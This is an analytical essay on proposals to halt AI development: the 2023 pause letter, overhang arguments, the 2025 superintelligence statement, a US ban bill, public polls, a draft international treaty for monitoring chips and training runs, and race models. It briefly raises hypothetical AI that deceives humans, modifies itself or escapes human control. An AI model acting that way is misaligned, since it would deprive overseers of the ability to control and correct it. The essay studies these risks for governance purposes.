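In *Pauses, parrots, and poor arguments*, the philosopher Bartek Chomanski (2023) draws on political philosophy and economics to argue that real-world constraints undermine both the FLI and DAIR statements. Both depend on regulators delivering what is asked of them, but real regulators may lack the knowledge or have other incentives. He concludes that the recommendations are "severely underargued", which is a fair verdict on the letter, but they could still be right. The alternative was to leave the decision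 to companies in a race, which also have bad incentives, so one would have to compare flawed regulators with flawed companies.

### The overhang argument

A different objection is that a pause could make AI more dangerous even if everyone obeyed it. This would make D, the reduction in expected harm from a halt that holds, negative. The argument has four steps:

1. What an AI system can do depends on how much computation goes into it and on how good the training methods are.
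2. A pause in large training runs does not stop chip makers from improving their chips, or researchers from finding better methods.
3. When the pause ends, developers can use all of these improvements at once. The unused chips and methods are the overhang.
4. AI then improves in one jump instead of several small steps, so people have less time to find and correct what goes wrong.

Nora Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) gives figures for the second step. From 2006 to 2021, the computation that a given sum could buy on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training, doubled about every 2.5 years. If this continues through a pause of T years, the same budget will buy 2^(T/2.5) times as much computation at the end as at the beginning.

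Take a company that spends the same amount on its largest training run every year, and call the size of its first run 1. This is how the runs grow with and without a five-year pause:

| Years from the start | No pause | Five-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.3 | none |
| 2 | 1.7 | none |
| 3 | 2.3 | none |
| 4 | 3.0 | none |
| 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Both companies reach the same point, but the one that paused gets there in a single step, without the four intermediate models in which its engineers would have seen what was starting to go wrong. If better methods had also halved the computation needed for a given result, its first new model would be equivalent to a run of size 8. After ten years, better chips alone would give a factor of 16.

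For six months the formula gives 2^0.2, or about 1.15. An extra 15 per cent of computation is a small jump, so on these figures the overhang argument has little force against the pause that FLI asked for. The jump could be larger if companies kept buying chips and saving money for one enormous run, but overhang is mainly a problem with long pauses.

Belrose thinks the steps matter because engineers make AI safe by correcting it. When each model is only modestly stronger than the last, they can use well-tested older systems to help check the new one. She expects almost all catastrophic risk from AI that pursues the wrong aims to come from sudden jumps. Lifting a pause gradually would help, but developers would still have to move faster than if there had been no pause. To rejoin the old trend five years after a five-year pause, the company in the example would need its training runs to grow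 by about 74 per cent a year instead of 32.

Belrose also points out that FLI's letter and most similar proposals leave out hardware, which suggests a way to avoid the problem. If a pause also stopped chips from improving and companies from stockpiling existing ones, no extra computing power would accumulate. If it only slowed improvement, so that computation per dollar doubled every five years, the jump in the example would be twofold instead of fourfold. Limits on research could likewise stop or slow improvements in training methods. FLI asked governments to track large pools of computing power, but that wouldn't stop anyone from enlarging them.

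I think this reply answers the overhang argument, but only by requiring a bigger halt. Scientists and ordinary consumers use GPUs too, so limiting them would cost more and meet far more opposition than limiting a few training runs, and policing research would be even harder.

Jeffrey Heninger of the research group AI Impacts questioned whether overhang happens. In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), he looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external stopped a technology, its inputs kept improving, and it then caught up quickly. He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled when the Second World War began in 1939. Jet engines improved in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet car first broke the record in 1963, and the record then rose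 very fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend.

Heninger suggests some reasons why catching up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. Investors and skilled people move to other fields and may not come back. A ban also reduces demand for the technology's inputs, and AI companies buy so many advanced chips that a long pause would probably slow chip development as well. Jet engines were different because racing drivers made up almost none of their market.

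His search is useful evidence against treating overhang as the normal result, though few of the technologies on his graphs had ever been banned and later allowed again. His explanations also fit long or open-ended bans best, since investors who knew that training would restart in six months would have little reason to leave. But six months is too short for much hardware to accumulate, so the overhang argument is weak against short pauses. It is uncertain against long ones because investors might leave.

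### The debate of September 2023

Belrose wrote her essay for a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. The debate took place in mid-September 2023, when the six months would have been about to end. Most participants thought AI was dangerous, some extremely so, but nobody argued for the pause that FLI had described.

Manheim, who favours a moratorium, called a voluntary six-month pause a distraction but credited it with making stronger measures easier to discuss. Nobody could monitor or enforce it, and companies might keep working as before and just delay their releases. If one company or country stopped alone, the least responsible developers would gain on it. Even Mati, whose post *Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments* included a link for readers who wanted to sign the letter, conceded that a six-month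 pause by a few individual laboratories would probably have done harm.

Manheim wanted an agreement between countries, run by a body that could change the rules as the technology changed. He proposed that every country immediately pass a law that would, from 2025, ban training or using systems larger than GPT-4 unless an international regulator had reviewed them. If negotiations failed, the ban would take effect anyway. Delay would therefore no longer favour the developers. The plan still requires many governments to bind themselves in advance, and none passed such a law.

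Belrose expected any pause that governments adopted to leave some countries out. Companies inside the pause would secretly rent computing power abroad or exploit loopholes in the definition of a banned model, and the least cautious researchers would move to countries that had not joined. She thought a worldwide pause would be worse, because enforcing it would need a global authority strong enough to risk permanent tyranny. That fear applies to indefinite bans much more than to six months of restraint by a few companies, though temporary measures sometimes become indefinite. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear plants for three months, and it eventually closed all its plants.

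Belrose also doubted that alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, would use the time well. She thinks they learn by testing ideas on strong models. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, they had no general system to study and produced mostly theory, much of which she considers wrong. But her comparison exaggerates what a pause in 2023 would have taken away, because researchers would still have had GPT-4, which was six months old at the time of the debate and which they had barely begun to understand.

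She was more optimistic than most participants about what they would find. Engineers can read and change every adjustable value in a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain, so she calls such networks "white boxes." But engineers can read the values without knowing what they do. Sébastien Bubeck, who had led a study of GPT-4 at Microsoft, answered "We have no idea" when Russell asked him whether the model had developed goals of its own.

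Other participants wanted to save the pause for later. Six months studying a model that is nearly dangerous should teach researchers more than six months studying GPT-4, and a company well ahead of its rivals could use its time ahead for safety work without anyone else's agreement. But the company may not know how large its lead is, or which model will be the dangerous one.

### What followed

No pause followed, and no government imposed the moratorium that the letter asked for as a fallback. In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI might therefore have paused for six months without changing its plans, which suggests that the request would have achieved little there. The companies trying to catch up had more to lose. Google said in May that it was training a model called Gemini, and in December it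 claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, thirteen days before the date on the letter he signed, and xAI released its first model in November.

By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had counted over 30 trained at GPT-4's scale, which it takes to be more than 10^25 FLOP. Companies could have trained most of them even if everyone had observed the full six-month pause.

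## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

FLI's next appeal was for a ban with no end date, on a kind of machine that nobody had built. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025, is thirty words long. Its signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", and they set two conditions for lifting it:

1. "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
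2. "strong public buy-in"

A short preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and states that many leading AI companies aim to build it within a decade. It lists fears ranging from people losing their economic value to human extinction.

According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the first signatories included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun. The Future of Life Institute counted over 15,000 signatures by the end of the first day. The statement's own page later showed 71,390, including 5,000 from a matching petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Institute's list of its open letters, which includes an item from March 2026, gives 134,015,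 more than four times its count for the 2023 letter. Many of the 2023 signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed disagreed with most of what they had signed. The 2025 statement gives people much less to disagree with because its thirty words leave most of the hard questions open.

### A different burden of proof

The 2023 limit was vague, but it would have stopped the next big training run, while the 2025 ban might not stop any for years. A company that expects its next model to fall short of superintelligence could sign the statement and keep training, and the statement contains no test for which training run should be the last.

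The ban would also last much longer than the six-month pause proposed in 2023. It would stay in place until both conditions are met, which may never happen.

This reverses the burden of proof. When a six-month pause runs out, developers go back to work unless somebody gives them a reason not to. Under the 2025 ban, they stay stopped until somebody shows that the work is safe. Whether that is reasonable depends on the stakes. Let q be the probability that a superintelligence built now would be safe, B the gain from having it now instead of later, and L the loss if it is not safe. Building it now is worthwhile only if

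qB > (1 − q)L, or equivalently q > L/(L + B).

If the loss would be 99 times the gain, people should wait until they are more than 99 per cent sure. Someone who thinks that millions of people will die because waiting delays cures will set B higher and accept more risk. The formula also assumes that the ban holds.

### Who decides that the conditions hold

FLI did not name anyone to certify a scientific consensus. An international panel could do it, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming, and the United Nations now has a scientific panel on AI. But AI researchers would have to agree about a machine before anyone built it, whereas climate scientists reached agreement largely by measuring something that was already happening. AI researchers would also have to agree that the machine *will* be built safely, which partly means predicting how companies and governments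 will behave.

Researchers are far from agreeing. Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The same article quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who sees no risk that superintelligence is coming but fears the "technofascists" who control existing software. It isn't obvious how a panel should count her, because she doesn't expect superintelligence to cause a disaster but hasn't said that anyone would build it safely. Many of the best-informed researchers also work for companies that would profit if the ban ended.

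Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, thought the statement too vague to turn into policy. He also asked how scientists could agree that superintelligence is safe if nobody may build it to find out. He thought some officially approved project would need an exemption, and whoever ran it would have a dangerous amount of power.

This is a good objection to the first condition. Drug regulators solve a similar problem by allowing small trials, but a small trial of a superintelligence could be as dangerous as a large one. The evidence would have to come from theory and from weaker systems, and it may never be enough to convince nearly everyone. Supporters can reply that if nobody can show the machine to be safe, nobody should build it. That position is consistent, but it would make the prohibition close to permanent.

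Russell, who signed the statement, described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense. FLI's stated aim, also modest, is to make it widely known that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A vague text can achieve that, though the word "prohibition" suggests a more ambitious aim.

Public buy-in is easier to measure, but FLI didn't specify which public. If one country votes to lift its ban, it exposes everyone else to the danger. The second condition also lets people refuse a perfectly controllable superintelligence for reasons other than safety, such as wanting to keep their jobs or disliking the idea. This revives Weizenbaum's view that there is work no machine should do, however well it does it, although he relied on the consciences of scientists and FLI would ask everyone.

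### Defining a machine that does not exist

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas tried to define superintelligence in law. They proposed to ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity, as Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Nobody could be sure a system met either test until someone had built it, and by then the ban would have failed.

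The bill therefore also covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Inspectors could test for these much earlier, but the list is too broad as it stands. Poker programs deceive people when they bluff, and nobody expects them to become superintelligent. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* raises a similar problem with the main definition. Computers have beaten people at particular tasks for decades, so regulators would have to decide when improvement across many tasks becomes unacceptable. They would need to decide carefully, because violators could go to prison for up to 20 years (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

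Governments have banned a weapon in advance at least once. In 1995 they agreed to prohibit lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. But those lasers have no peaceful use, and a treaty can define them by their purpose. A superintelligence would probably come out of the same kind of training run as a useful model, which would make it harder to ban separately.

Banning an activity may be easier than banning a level of intelligence. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), FLI's president, asked governments to halt development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI. Inspectors could look for such research without judging how intelligent the resulting system would be, but they would still have to distinguish it from the ordinary use of AI to write code.

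Some critics think existing law is enough. TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over ‘AI doom’ fears* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, who put the chance that the world ends in 2030 at zero and wanted governments to apply existing liability laws first. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also thought competition and liability give companies enough reason to be careful. Liability works reasonably well for harm that a company can pay for, but it cannot deter a company from risking a loss far larger than everything it owns, or an extinction that would leave nobody to sue.

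### A moratorium to protect the machines

These proposals aim to protect people, but in 2021 the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed a moratorium to protect machines. He argued for a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that directly aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Because software is easy to copy, he feared that people would create suffering on an enormous scale before they understood what they had made. He thought further research might justify ending the ban sooner or extending it. His argument assumes that machines could feel. The others need no such assumption, because a machine can be dangerous without feeling anything. Most of the experts whom Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed in 2025 thought that digital minds, computer systems with experiences of their own, are possible in principle. Waiting would give researchers time to learn how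 to recognise such minds, and would spare their makers the choice between running a suffering system and deleting it. But a ban could also block the experiments researchers need to learn this, and a rule against *knowingly* taking the risk would give companies a reason not to investigate it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, is worried about people instead. He wants developers to remove speculation about consciousness from training documents, because he thinks a machine that believes it has rights may be impossible to control.

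### What the public wants

Polls in 2025 and 2026 found that many people want more caution, but how many depends a good deal on the question. In a poll of Americans that FLI published alongside its statement, 64 per cent felt that nobody should develop superhuman AI before there is proof that it is safe, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development, according to a comment under plex's Effective Altruism Forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). The blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reported this as 64 per cent agreement with the statement. This slightly overstates the result, since someone can think that companies ought to wait without wanting a law to make them.

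In March 2026 the campaigners behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* published a survey that did ask about a prohibition. Of 1,004 likely voters in the United States, 69 per cent wanted to prohibit superintelligence until a condition had been met. Both polls came from people who favour restrictions, and few respondents will say that a company should build something before it is safe.

A poll for *Politico* asked people to choose between two views: that AI is already good enough and developers should pause to reduce the risks, or that they should continue for the sake of significant benefits. The research firm Public First questioned over 2,000 people in each of six countries on 13–15 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 points, according to Irtafax's Ukrainian-language report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. Support for a pause ranged from 45 per cent in Germany to 51 per cent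 in Britain, according to *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, and support for continuing ranged from about 31 to 40 per cent.

The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that of 2,064 American adults, 48 per cent wanted a pause, 31 per cent wanted to continue and 22 per cent didn't know. Even people who voted for Trump in 2024 preferred a pause, but only by 44 per cent to 40.

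Support falls again when stopping altogether is an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a survey of 2,051 American adults from 16–18 September 2026, in which most wanted to slow AI development and very few wanted to stop it completely. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published in October, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the speed about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

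These figures show no strong public support for building superintelligence, so FLI's second condition clearly does not hold. But the three later polls asked about AI in general, so they are weaker evidence about public support for a ban limited to superintelligence, which might attract people who would oppose a wider halt.

### From petition to parliament

In February 2026, while governments met for an AI summit in New Delhi, the Labour peer and former minister Lord Hunt of Kings Heath called on Britain to lead the way to an international moratorium. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt argued that companies cannot stop by themselves, because each speeds up for fear of the others. He thought even the leading military powers had an interest in a halt, since they could lose control of their own weapons. He cited as precedents the nuclear treaty of the 1980s and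 the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98 per cent of nations have ratified.

Hunt also wrote that Britain had regulated powerful technologies before they fully materialised, citing its standards for in vitro fertilisation (IVF). This is a weak precedent, because Parliament passed its licensing law in 1990, twelve years after the first IVF baby was born in England. Britain has experience negotiating treaties, but the companies that would have to stop are mostly American and Chinese, so Britain could lead only through diplomacy.

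World leaders discussed AI at the UN General Assembly that September. Aguirre's account of the week includes calls for control and a slower pace, but mentions no government asking for a ban. Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. António Guterres, the secretary-general, called for "responsible pacing", and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre welcomed the calls but wanted countries to act at once. He asked for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, licences, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and the exclusion of companies that fail basic safety requirements.

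Sanders and Casar published their bill in the same week. Sanders had already dismissed the slowdown that some company leaders were proposing. In a post reproduced in the Hindustan Times' *'Hit brakes, ban superintelligence'*, he said that when you are racing towards a cliff, "you don't just ease up on the gas ...". The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas FLI's statement sets conditions for lifting its ban. The bill would also pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

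Some people who shared their worry did not support them. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the two men for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry is allowed to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair argument for regulation, but it doesn't resolve the objection, because a rule that binds only American companies leaves Chinese ones free to continue. The bill would at least have the new department seek international agreements to ban superintelligence.

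The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027. Sanders demanded both measures from the new majority, along with a moratorium on data centres. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. It also warns that divided government makes any new law uncertain.

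Trump could veto a ban, and overriding the veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the Democrats at 259 or more in the House and 56 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat's support, an override would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In December, Sanders called AI a national emergency and said he would revive the bill in January.

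## A draft treaty to halt AI, and whether rival states would keep it

An American ban would leave Chinese companies free to continue, so supporters of a halt need an agreement that both countries would sign and keep. In November 2025, four researchers at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It describes how governments could carry out the prohibition that FLI's statement had just called for, and most of it deals with how inspectors could catch a country that cheats. Other researchers have used game theory to study whether a country would want to cheat.

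### What countries would promise

Under Article I, each country promises not to build superintelligence and to stop any work that brings it materially closer, because nobody knows which step would produce it.

Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the article adds a presumption that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This avoids the difficulty that Sanders and Casar faced in defining a machine that doesn't exist, but it also means the treaty forbids a lot of harmless training.

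Article III puts the United States and China in charge as the first members of an Executive Council, which acts only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body counts chips, reviews training runs and proposes changes to the rules. Its director can tighten a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Taiwan is an awkward case because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, but China does not recognise Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept the rules without signing, as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

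Article IV limits training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a finished model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. FLI's 2023 letter would have allowed models up to the level of GPT-4, which probably took more than ten times the treaty's upper limit. The treaty would let people keep using the 50 to 100 models that had exceeded the limit by mid-2025, partly because developers had published many of them and nobody could get the copies back. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop people from greatly improving those models.

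Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but no one can reliably predict those before training. They also expect training methods to keep improving until the treaty takes effect, and they chose low limits to leave a margin. They cite as precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits forced navies to scrap dozens of existing warships.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors can't enforce a limit on training unless they know where the chips are. Article V therefore requires countries to declare every cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s, which are made by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025. Countries would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them into declared facilities, and would then update the list every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, though the owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a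 larger data centre and use it remotely.

The number 16 comes from the training limits. On fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations, the lower limit, so someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could pass it unnoticed. At the same efficiency, reaching the upper limit of 10^24 would take two years.

Under Article VI, inspectors would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility. Few companies can make these chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds all the machines that print the most advanced circuits, and two or three companies dominate the supply of the memory that AI chips need. The Council could also cap annual AI chip production to prevent any country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the treaty.

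Under Article VII, inspectors would check what the declared chips are doing. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure how much power the chips draw, or repeat some of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. With 2025 methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. Slow cables would therefore let a data centre run a chatbot but not train a new one. If the Technical Body could not verify what some chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off.

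### One training run under the treaty

Suppose a company owns 512 H100s, worth about $16 million at 2025 prices, and wants to train a new model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. At the same efficiency, this would take about a week. The cluster is 32 times as large as the treaty allows outside a declared facility, and the run falls between the two main limits. The treaty would require the following:

1. The company's government lists the location, type, number and, where it can, serial numbers of the chips, and gives inspectors access to them.
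2. Before training starts, the government sends the Technical Body an estimate of the FLOP and gives its staff supervised access to all the training code and data.
3. Inspectors check that the code uses only methods on an approved list.
4. Inspectors representing the United States and China, physically present at the site, approve the run in writing. Either side can refuse or demand changes.
5. During training, the company makes only small changes that the Technical Body approved in advance. The Technical Body can ask for copies of the unfinished model, and can order a pause if it finds worrying abilities.
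6. The company hands over the finished model if the Technical Body asks for it.

If the company used the same 3 × 10^23 FLOP to improve a model that existed before the treaty, it would break the 10^23 limit. Training a new model with ten times as much compute would also be illegal without a special exemption. A run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP would need no approval, but it would still take place in a monitored building.

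The fourth requirement would probably meet the most resistance. A company in California would need a Chinese official's signature to train a model much smaller than many already on sale. The draft forbids inspectors from taking data away, but they would still learn a lot about how the company works. Either government could also refuse approval just to hold back a competitor, and Article IV doesn't require it to give a good reason.

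### Policing research

A limit on computation weakens as training methods improve, so Article VIII restricts research as well. It covers research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. Nobody could fund, publish or teach research that the Technical Body classes as prohibited. Work on particular uses such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling would remain legal.

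Because the treaty restricts research and chips together, the overhang argument has little force against it.

AI research is harder to detect than data centres. Article IX proposes interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred may be essential. They cite a centre founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. According to the draft's own commentary, a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI unnoticed.

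The treaty is narrower than the relinquishment that Kurzweil thought only a totalitarian state could enforce, but its ban on teaching and publishing would still seriously restrict free speech. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone at a private company. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that is constitutional. Its best opportunity came in 1979, when the government went to court to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

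### Catching and punishing cheats

Article X relies heavily on national intelligence agencies, which would watch other countries by satellite and other means. It also offers asylum to people who report violations. If someone produced credible evidence of a secret site, the Council could order a challenge inspection, and inspectors would have to get access within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year.

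A major weakness of this plan is that challenge inspections need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own secret site. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, and the accused country has no vote. They may have dropped this rule because they thought neither superpower would accept it. Routine monitoring of declared sites would continue even after a veto, but a country that cheated would presumably use an undeclared site.

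Under Article XI, an accused country has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council can then demand more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions.

Article XII allows force as a last resort. Any member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage, seize or destroy the equipment, even in a country that never signed. It must act proportionately, publish its reasons when security permits, and stop once the threat is over. This is Yudkowsky's proposed airstrike on a rogue data centre, with legal conditions. Scher and colleagues base it on the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers deny that it permits force against a more distant threat.

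The prospect of force might deter a small country. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so neither could safely bomb the other's data centres. The treaty would therefore depend mainly on both countries wanting to keep it.

### How long, and what could go wrong

The halt would last until AI stopped being catastrophically dangerous, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a several-year record of solving problems and agree that their methods work, and strong controls on misuse are in place. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last much longer because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

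They acknowledge that their proposal would mean giving up useful AI, America's lead, some industrial secrets and a lot of investors' money. They also admit it has several technical weaknesses.

- The limits are guesses. Nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model.
- Small clusters are hard to find. Intelligence agencies can easily locate 100,000 chips in one place and probably 10,000, but 1,000 is uncertain and fewer than 100 may be very difficult.
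- Secure monitoring devices built into chips are probably two to five years away, so inspectors would have to be there in person.
- The chips would still exist. A country that left the treaty could start a large training run quickly, whereas if everyone had destroyed their chips and factories it might need a decade to rebuild.
- Inspectors can tell whether someone is training a model much more easily than they can tell what someone is doing with a finished one.

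The last weakness gets worse with time. In August 2025 the researchers thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to help build superintelligence. Once a finished model can do AI research, governments have to police its use as well as its training, which takes far more intrusive inspection.

Scher and colleagues also accept that a government could misuse the treaty's powers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That argument is reasonable if one expects superintelligence soon and thinks its makers could control it. Scher and colleagues doubt that they could, so their main reason for wanting a halt is the risk of extinction.

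If the treaty began to fail, leaders might have to either accept the risk that someone was secretly building superintelligence or take the risk of abandoning the treaty to build it first.

### The race objection as a game

The race objection is that rivals who continue will overtake whoever stops. Scher and colleagues accept this as an argument against stopping alone. They estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, they might gain a couple of years.

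A stronger version of the objection is that each state has a reason to cheat on the treaty even if it would prefer that both stopped. The table below ranks the outcomes for two states from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with state A's ranking first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 instead of 1. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to pause does not solve it, because each state would still gain by breaking the promise.

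The ranking assumes that winning the race alone is the best outcome, but the winner might lose control of the AI it built. If that danger makes winning alone worse than a shared pause, the 3 and the 4 swap, and a shared pause is stable because neither state gains by leaving it. A mutual race is also stable, because pausing while the other state races is still the worst outcome. The two states therefore have to trust each other enough to reach the better result.

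So the strength of the race objection depends on how bad a loss of control would be compared with the prize for winning.

### When a pause serves both states

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put numbers on that comparison. Their paper has not been through peer review, and two of them, including Aguirre, are affiliated with FLI, which campaigns for a prohibition. But the algebra is short enough to check. In their model, each of two states either races or pauses. A state that wins while racing has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and a state that wins after pausing has none. The model has four variables:

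- The *capability gap* is how far one state is ahead of the other. If it is zero, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice.
- The *winner's advantage*, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The *cost of uncontrolled superintelligence*, C, is what both states lose in a catastrophe, measured against the value of a safe win.
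- *Technological uncertainty*, σ, is high when nobody is sure whether superintelligence is possible or what it would take. The higher it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed affects the result.

Let s be the chance that a racing winner keeps control (0.85), r the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and b = (1 − s)/σ the boost from neglecting safety. A state will keep to a shared pause if

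C ≥ rW(1 − e^(−b))/(1 − s) − 1.

It will pause even against a rival who races if

C ≥ rsW(e^b − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

Take two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. By racing against a rival who pauses, a state raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. These are its expected payoffs for three values of C:

| This state | Its rival | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
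| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

At C = 1, losing control is as bad as winning is good, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 3, a state that abandons a shared pause sees its payoff fall from 0.50 to 0.33, so the pause is stable, but a state that expects its rival to race should race too. At C = 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does. A shared pause becomes stable when C reaches about 1.59, and pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does at about 8.9.

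The lower figure is surprisingly small. A government has reason to keep a shared pause if it thinks losing control would be twice as bad as supremacy would be good, and most people would say extinction is far worse than that. The result depends on the other numbers. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, the first threshold would rise to about 2.9. It would fall to about 0.8 if the loser still got a little of the benefit (W = 0.7), or if uncertainty were twice as high.

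A large gap between the states makes agreement harder. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. At C = 3, the trailing state can raise its chance from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, which is worth the risk. The leader would still rather pause, a case Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". The trailing state will keep a shared pause only if C is at least about 3.6, more than twice the value needed when the states are evenly matched. If the United States is as far ahead as its government claims, the treaty has to appeal to China above all, and chip export controls that widen the gap make that harder.

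### What the model leaves out

A "pause" in this model is very different from the treaty's halt. After both states pause, one of them still wins the race safely, so each expects half the prize. Under a halt that lasted decades, nobody would win anything for a long time. If governments valued that outcome at 0.25 instead of 0.50, the first threshold between equals would rise from 1.59 to about 3.6.

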